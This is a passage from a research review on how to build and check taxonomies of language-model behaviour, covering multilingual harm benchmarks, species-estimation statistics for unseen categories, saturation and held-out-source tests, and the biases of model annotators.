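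The models often failed to apply a norm they could recognise. They recognised the breach 83.2% of the time when it was the main subject of a short request, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a larger task. For Grok 4.20, the rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. A category for lack of cultural knowledge would miss this behaviour, because the model can recognise the breach but doesn't bring it up. An annotator who doesn't know the norm would miss it too, because nothing in the reply shows that something was left out.

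### Local categories and a shared list

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) was an early attempt to record both kinds of harm. For the Aya red-teaming dataset, paid native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts and labelled each one "global" or "local". People everywhere recognise global harms as harmful, while recognising local harms requires knowledge of a culture or its history. The labels let researchers compare how models handle the two, but they don't identify the type of local harm, so a caste insult in Hindi and an ethnic slur in Serbian would get the same label.

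Categories written for one place describe that place's problems better. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items for BengaliMoralBench (2026), on topics such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. Mustafa and Wu give the benchmark full marks for involving the community throughout. But a model's score on power-cut etiquette can't be compared with anything in a Polish benchmark. Local work is also expensive, and local authors can be unrepresentative, as in one Arabic dataset where about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

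XL-SafetyBench divides harms into five broad areas. For each of its ten countries, every area has five subcategories shared by all the countries, such as election disinformation, and five specific to that country, such as *jeonse* fraud in South Korea. Developers can compare countries on the 25 shared subcategories and use each country's other 25 to find local problems.

The way the local subcategories are chosen limits which harms they can add to the taxonomy. A language model with web search proposes candidates, a second model screens them, and two native speakers rank the rest. The speakers can reject a bad candidate, but they aren't asked to suggest ones the model missed. A harm that people know about mainly from conversation, or one outside the five broad areas, is therefore unlikely to be included. IMDA's workshops were better in this respect because participants could name a bias that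 was not on the list.

Ten leading models gave unsafe replies to 44.2% of attacks in the shared subcategories and 45.3% in the local ones. The figures are similar because the researchers put local details into the shared prompts too, and kept only attacks that had already worked on another model, which tends to even out the difficulty. A behaviour can deserve its own category even if it is no more common than the others, because developers have to know that something like *jeonse* fraud exists before they can try to prevent it.

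Keeping both the shared and local lists seems best, as it was for agents, where developers can match a system's own failure categories to a public list. A local category that appears in several countries, as regional prejudice did in Singapore's exercise, can move to the shared list.

Nearly all of this work concerns harm, prejudice and taboo, so there is little evidence about ordinary behaviour, such as whether a model reasons differently in Hindi, asks fewer questions in Thai or addresses an elderly patient too casually in Korean. None of these studies derived categories separately from comparable conversations in several languages and then compared the lists. Doing so would show directly which categories an English taxonomy lacks, if native speakers checked the annotator model in each language.

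## Estimating what a taxonomy has missed and widening its sources

The categories that turned up only once or twice let a taxonomy's builder estimate how common the missing behaviours are, but not what they are. The method comes from ecology. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) tells the story and distinguishes how many species exist from how many new ones a further trip of a given length will find, two questions that people often confuse. Statisticians have asked the same about the words Shakespeare knew but never used (Cui, *The Statistical Compass*, 2026). In a behaviour taxonomy, the categories correspond to species and the labelled instances to captured butterflies.

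### What the rare categories reveal

Suppose an annotator labels 200 randomly chosen instances of behaviour and finds 30 categories, of which 12 occur once and 6 occur twice. Now imagine removing one instance and checking whether its category appears among the other 199. It will be missing only if the category occurred once. Twelve of the 200 possible removals therefore produce a "new" behaviour, so the next instance should have about a 12 in 200 chance of being new too. This is the Good-Turing estimate, where f₁ is the number of categories seen once and *n* is the number of instances:

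unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

Unseen mass is the share of behaviour in the population that belongs to categories nobody has seen yet, not the share of categories that are missing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which applies these methods to the different meanings in a model's answers, describes a conversion that treats the two as equal. In the example, it would give 30 / 0.94, or about 32 categories. This estimate would be right if all categories were equally common, but unseen categories are usually rarer than the others, so more of them fit into the same 6%.

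The Chao1 estimate allows for this by using f₂, the number of categories seen twice. An extension of the Good-Turing argument puts the combined share of the categories seen once at 2f₂/n, which is also 6% here. There are 12 of them, so each accounts for about 0.5% of behaviour. If the unseen categories were equally common, it would take 12 of them to make up the unseen 6%. In general:

total categories ≈ categories seen + f₁² / (2f₂) = 30 + 144 / 12 = 42

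The unseen categories are probably rarer than those seen once, so 42 is best read as a minimum. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) shows how much Chao1 can underestimate. In its example, a model answered one question 15 times, and its answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once and two twice. To test the estimators, the researchers assumed that another 21 meanings existed, each with a probability of 1%. Good-Turing estimated the total probability of the unseen meanings at 20%, close to the assumed 21%. Chao1 estimated the number of unseen meanings at 2.25, compared with the assumed 21.

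The estimated number of categories is also more sensitive to chance than the unseen mass is. If two of the six categories seen twice had been seen only once, the unseen mass in the first example would rise from 6% to about 7%, but the estimated total would jump from 42 to about 55. A builder should therefore trust the unseen mass more.

A category seen only once is almost as hard to define as one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning to cases that a machine-learning system has met fewer than a chosen number of times. A builder who wants at least two instances of a behaviour before defining it would add the 6% share for categories seen once to the 6% for unseen categories in the example, giving 12%.

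### How much more labelling would find

The Good-Toulmin formula forecasts how many new categories a further sample will contain. If the new sample is *t* times as large as the first:

new categories ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

The first term assumes that new categories will keep appearing at the current rate. The later terms correct for the slowdown as repeats become more common. Suppose that 4 of the 30 categories occurred three times and the other 8 about 20 times each. For another 100 instances, *t* is 0.5 and the forecast is 6 − 1.5 + 0.5, or 5 new categories. If labelling 100 instances takes a day, the builder can decide whether five new categories are worth a day's work.

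The forecast becomes unreliable for much larger samples. With 400 new instances, *t* is 2, and a single category seen 20 times changes the answer by 2²⁰, or about a million. According to Eriksson, the formula is suitable up to about *t* = 1. Smoothed versions give the later terms less weight and work for larger *t*, but their range grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Forecasting beyond that range requires an assumption about how quickly frequency falls off among the rare categories.

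### Stopping at saturation

Builders more often stop at saturation, when new material stops producing new categories. One widely used rule is to stop after at least 13 documents if the last three added nothing. *Big Meaning* (Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong, 2025) tested this rule on 2,530 Malaysian news articles about refugees. Three people coded two samples of the articles, one random and one selected using a language model's labels to be rich in different ideas. Counting only codes that occurred at least three times, they had found 9 codes when the random sample met the rule and 22 when the selected sample did. The total number of codes, including rarer ones, was still rising in both samples.

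Part of the apparent saturation came from how the researchers counted codes. They selected the codes that occurred at least three times, then recorded where each first appeared. A code that first appears in the last article or two will seldom reach three occurrences, so the curve flattens whether or not there are more codes to find. When the researchers instead counted each code from its third occurrence, they saw no sign of saturation. The number of broad themes did level off, so the same set of articles can be large enough to identify a taxonomy's broad categories but far too small to identify its most specific ones.

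For error taxonomies, Arbuzov and colleagues suggest drawing samples of different sizes from one setting and counting the failure types in each. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did this for debates between agents. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, then checked how many of its 26 narrowest categories appeared in smaller samples.

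| Debates sampled | Narrow categories found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty debates also contained every category at the two broader levels. This suggests that a small sample can provide the outline of a taxonomy, which is useful for planning. But the researchers measured the curve against the finished list, so it had to end at 100% and can't show whether another 3,000 debates would add any categories.

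Saturation also depends on the coder, because a coder can stop finding new distinctions while the material still contains more. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared coders on transcripts from 99 participants. One language model found nothing new after 15 to 20 participants, and a version with added background knowledge found nothing new after 10 to 15. The human coding needed all 99 transcripts to saturate some codes, such as those about the realism of a virtual-reality simulation.

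A Good-Turing estimate shares that last weakness because it uses the same reader's labels. But it estimates how much behaviour is still unseen, whereas saturation yields only a decision to stop, and the estimate is often worryingly high. If 6% of behaviour is still unseen, three instances in a row will contain nothing new 83% of the time. Even 20 in a row with nothing new are compatible with up to about 14% of behaviour being unseen.

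### Independent draws and fixed boundaries

The estimates assume that the instances are independent draws from one population. Butterflies of one species gather in the same places, so Eriksson suggests treating days rather than specimens as independent. Model outputs also cluster. An agent that loops may produce 50 instances of one failure in a single trace, and thousands of WildChat conversations used variations of one Midjourney prompt. These repeats inflate *n* without adding much evidence, which makes the unseen mass look smaller than it is.

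A builder can count each category at most once per trace, or once per user if one person contributed many traces. Dividing the number of categories found in only one trace by the number of traces then gives the expected number of new categories in the next trace. Eriksson proves that the Good-Toulmin forecast still works well for such grouped data, provided that no group is too large. This limit is necessary because if every animal on an island lived in one cave, an expedition that missed the cave would find no evidence of them.

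Sampling from one population also means that, as with any sample coverage figure, a 6% estimate from English conversations implies nothing about Hindi.

The second assumption, that category boundaries are fixed, is harder to meet for behaviours than for butterfly species. Suppose one of the 30 categories is "invents a source" and has five instances: a book, a court case, a website, a quotation and a medical trial. If an annotator splits it into five categories with one instance each, the Good-Turing estimate rises from 6% to 8.5%, even though the model's outputs are the same.

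Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, provide data that show how large this effect can be. They collected 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each with a taxonomy by experts, and asked models to organise the same papers. The categories are research topics, but the problem of where to draw boundaries is the same. The surveys have 53 papers on average, so the averages for each builder yield a rough Good-Turing figure:

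| Builder | Categories | Categories with one paper | Implied unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28.3 | 43.5% | 23% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 15.9 | 21.2% | 6% |
| Experts | 14.0 | 17.0% | 4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 11.0 | 5.1% | 1% |

Every builder divided the same papers, so the range from 1% to 23% in the last column comes entirely from how finely each one divided them. The column isn't a serious estimate of missing topics, because survey authors don't choose papers at random.

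Good-Turing uses the number of categories seen only once to estimate how much a taxonomy has missed, so removing rare labels makes the estimate too low. Pitre and colleagues told their annotator model not to keep tiny one-off labels when it consolidated the categories. In the finished taxonomy, only one narrow category, sycophancy, appears just once among roughly 15,000 labels. Good-Turing would therefore put the chance that the next label belongs to an unseen category below 0.01%. Yet when people described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates without seeing the taxonomy, 6.6% of the errors they identified matched none of its narrow categories. The estimate has to be calculated after merging different names for the same behaviour but before removing rare labels.

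### Uses on language models

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies a smoothed Good-Toulmin estimate to models' knowledge. Its system, KnowSum, prompts a model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. It discards names that it can't verify and merges those that lead to the same web page. It then estimates how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers, based on how many appeared once, twice and so on. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

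The general point is sound, because a model can rarely mention a theorem that it has learned. The totals are less convincing, because extrapolating by a factor of 100 goes well beyond the horizon that Eriksson describes. The natural logarithm of 600,000 answers is only about 13. Some results also contradict each other. Li and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B has learned 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. At least one figure must be badly wrong, since the second group includes the first.

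KnowSum can use a web page or an entry in a medical database to determine whether two names mean the same thing. No comparable reference exists for behaviours, so builders of a behaviour taxonomy have to write definitions and keep them unchanged while counting.

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviours, but only ones that already have a name, so their forecasts don't estimate what a taxonomy has missed. They extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test. In the misuse experiments, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, which is the main restriction of the species methods.

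### Leaving out a whole source

A builder has to try a taxonomy on a different population to learn how well it works there. A held-out-source test does this with material the builder already has.

1. Choose a source to leave out, such as one model, dataset, language or domain. Build the taxonomy from the others, but keep some of their outputs aside too.
2. Fix the definitions.
3. Have the annotator label both sets of unused outputs, with "none of these" as an option.
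4. Compare the shares that fit no category, then repeat the test with a different source left out.

Suppose 4% of the unused outputs from the familiar sources fit no category, compared with 15% of those from the left-out source. The taxonomy's coverage is then 11 percentage points lower on the left-out source. Without the 4% figure, the builder might attribute all 15 points to the change of source. With 200 outputs in each group, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points, so small tests can detect only large losses.

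Strict instructions or very broad categories can keep "none of these" artificially small. The builder should also read the outputs that fit nowhere, because some may be noise. A stricter check is to have people describe the outputs before they see the categories, as Pitre and colleagues did. But their sample came from the debates used to build the taxonomy, so it didn't test a new source.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a partial test across models, using automatic detectors to sort reasoning into fixed types. No type's share differed by more than 3.4% between two groups of models, although both groups included Qwen models. The detectors also found a full range of types in a Gemma model left out of the main analysis. This is good evidence that the detectors work on more than one kind of model, but two models can have similar shares of the listed types while one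 of them also does something that isn't on the list.

### Separating models from datasets

A held-out source may differ in more than one way from the sources used to build the taxonomy. Suppose a builder developed the taxonomy from model A's answers to coding questions and tested it on model B's answers to medical questions. The loss of 11 points could come from the change of model or the change of questions. Crossed sampling separates the two effects by giving every model the same prompts from every dataset. The invented figures below show the share of outputs that fit no category.

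| | Coding questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 13% |
| Model B | 6% | 15% |

Changing the questions adds 9 points for either model, and changing the model adds 2 points for either set. The builder should therefore look for more medical material before adding more models. If the bottom-right figure were 30%, the two effects together would not explain it, and model B would probably be doing something in medical conversations that neither model does elsewhere.

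Pitre and colleagues used matched comparisons of this kind to study the causes of failure, running different designs on the same questions and changing one feature at a time. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also made consensus errors, such as agreeing too early, less common overall. But these errors made up a larger share of the debates that still failed in tool-using systems, so someone comparing only the failures might wrongly conclude that tools cause them.

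Increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but it changed the kinds that occurred. Reasoning errors became less common, while the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. A taxonomy built only from small teams would have been based on fewer examples of that behaviour.

A fully crossed design quickly becomes large. Five models, five datasets and four languages make 100 combinations, and 40 outputs from each would total 4,000. A builder can start with two models, two datasets and two languages. Matching prompts across languages means translating them, and translated prompts rarely bring out behaviour specific to one language. The builder can look for that behaviour with a second set of prompts written by native speakers, but any difference in the results could then come from the prompts as well as the language.

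### The annotator as a source

The annotator also affects what a taxonomy contains, so the same tests should cover it. A builder can give two annotators the same outputs, have each write a taxonomy, and count the categories in each that have no counterpart in the other. Comparing both taxonomies with one written by experts is better still, as two 2026 studies have done.

In *TaxoBench*, GPT-5.6-sol produced twice as many categories as the experts, while Gemini-3.1-Pro produced fewer. Every model produced shallower taxonomies than the experts. In 70 runs by current and earlier models, the taxonomies averaged between 2.99 and 3.97 levels, compared with 4.86 for the experts. Two people given the same task for ten of the surveys averaged 4.60 and 4.70 levels, so the task itself doesn't explain the difference.

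Replacing the three-level example in the models' prompt with a five-level one made little difference for two of the four models tested. Asking explicitly for about five levels worked better, and GPT-5 then matched the experts' average depth. It did so by splitting its categories further. The average number of categories rose from 19.5 to 35.1, and two-thirds of them contained a single paper. Its agreement with the experts about which papers belong together fell by half. Building a deeper taxonomy seems to require judging which distinctions matter most, and asking for more levels doesn't supply that judgement.

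However, more than one taxonomy can be correct, so a model that groups papers differently from a published survey may have found a reasonable alternative. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for identical groups. Models scored about 36% against the experts, while the two people scored 23% against each other.

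The software-engineering study by Nakashima and colleagues is closer to behaviour, because most of its categories describe faults in programs. They compared eight expert taxonomies with ones generated by two automated methods, each run with five models. TnT-LLM, whose batch procedure ErrorMap adapted, recovered 87–90% of the experts' categories when similar wording counted as a match. CLIMB, which clusters embeddings first, recovered 77–85%. One research team had spent 328 hours building two of the taxonomies by hand, while TnT-LLM needed a little over two hours.

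A long list makes high recovery easier, because each extra category is another chance to match. For problems in software that combines quantum and classical computing, the experts' taxonomy had 92 entries across all levels. TnT-LLM produced 307 on average, even though its instructions specified the experts' number of categories, and it recovered 96% of the experts' categories. The measure has no penalty for the surplus. Some of the extra entries may be real discoveries, but nobody checked how many. CLIMB stayed close to the right size because the researchers fixed its number of clusters, but it sometimes produced overlapping categories. For example, a failed connection to a download server could go under either "Network Dependency Failures" or "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness".

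### What several annotators can correct

As with LOT, repeating a run with the same annotator reduces random variation but doesn't remove the annotator's consistent tendencies. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) tested one automated taxonomy builder on two collections of customer feedback and found the same faults in all four runs.

Annotator models from different families can correct habits that they don't share. If GPT divides a category into five and Gemini keeps it whole, a person can look at the examples and decide which distinctions are worth having. A second family may also name a behaviour that the first missed, but combining the lists by majority vote can discard it. Suppose each of three annotators has a 30% chance of noticing a rare behaviour, independently of the others. At least one will notice it 66% of the time, but at least two will do so only 22% of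 the time. A majority vote is sensible for assigning labels, but here it would discard most of the rare behaviours that the annotators found. When the aim is to find categories, it is better to keep every proposal and have a person check those that only one annotator made.

The calculation assumes that the annotators work independently, which is doubtful when they are language models. Every model tested in *TaxoBench* built shallow taxonomies, so adding another model to the panel would probably not have produced a deep one. A prompt that asks only about errors will restrict every annotator in the same way. Models trained on similar text may also name the same behaviours and miss the same ones. People, including some who know the language or subject concerned, should therefore read some of the outputs without seeing the models' proposals.

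Using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee quality either. Nakashima and colleagues had five models rate the quality of taxonomies for one dataset and compared their ratings with those of two people. Three models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other (0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance). Llama 4 Maverick scored about −0.15. The researchers excluded it and another weak model from the panel. Any builder can likewise compare models against a small set of human labels and exclude the weak ones.

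### Choosing what to add

The held-out tests show a builder which sources to add first. If leaving out Hindi lowers the score by 11 points and leaving out one more English-speaking model lowers it by 1, the next batch should be in Hindi. Pooling many models, searching for strange behaviour and building a new list for each system can all add categories, but each addresses a different gap.

Choosing what to read within a source can save a lot of work. In an experiment by Flanders and colleagues, people assigned about twice as many distinct codes per page to articles selected with a language model's help as to random ones. Because people still chose the codes, the model influenced only what they read. A first attempt at selection, using cruder labels, had done no better than chance, and any selection by a model may miss interesting material.

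Selected material is also not a random sample, so the Good-Turing estimate doesn't apply to it. A builder who wants both more categories and a valid estimate of how much is still missing needs two samples from each source, a selected one for the search and a random one for the estimate.
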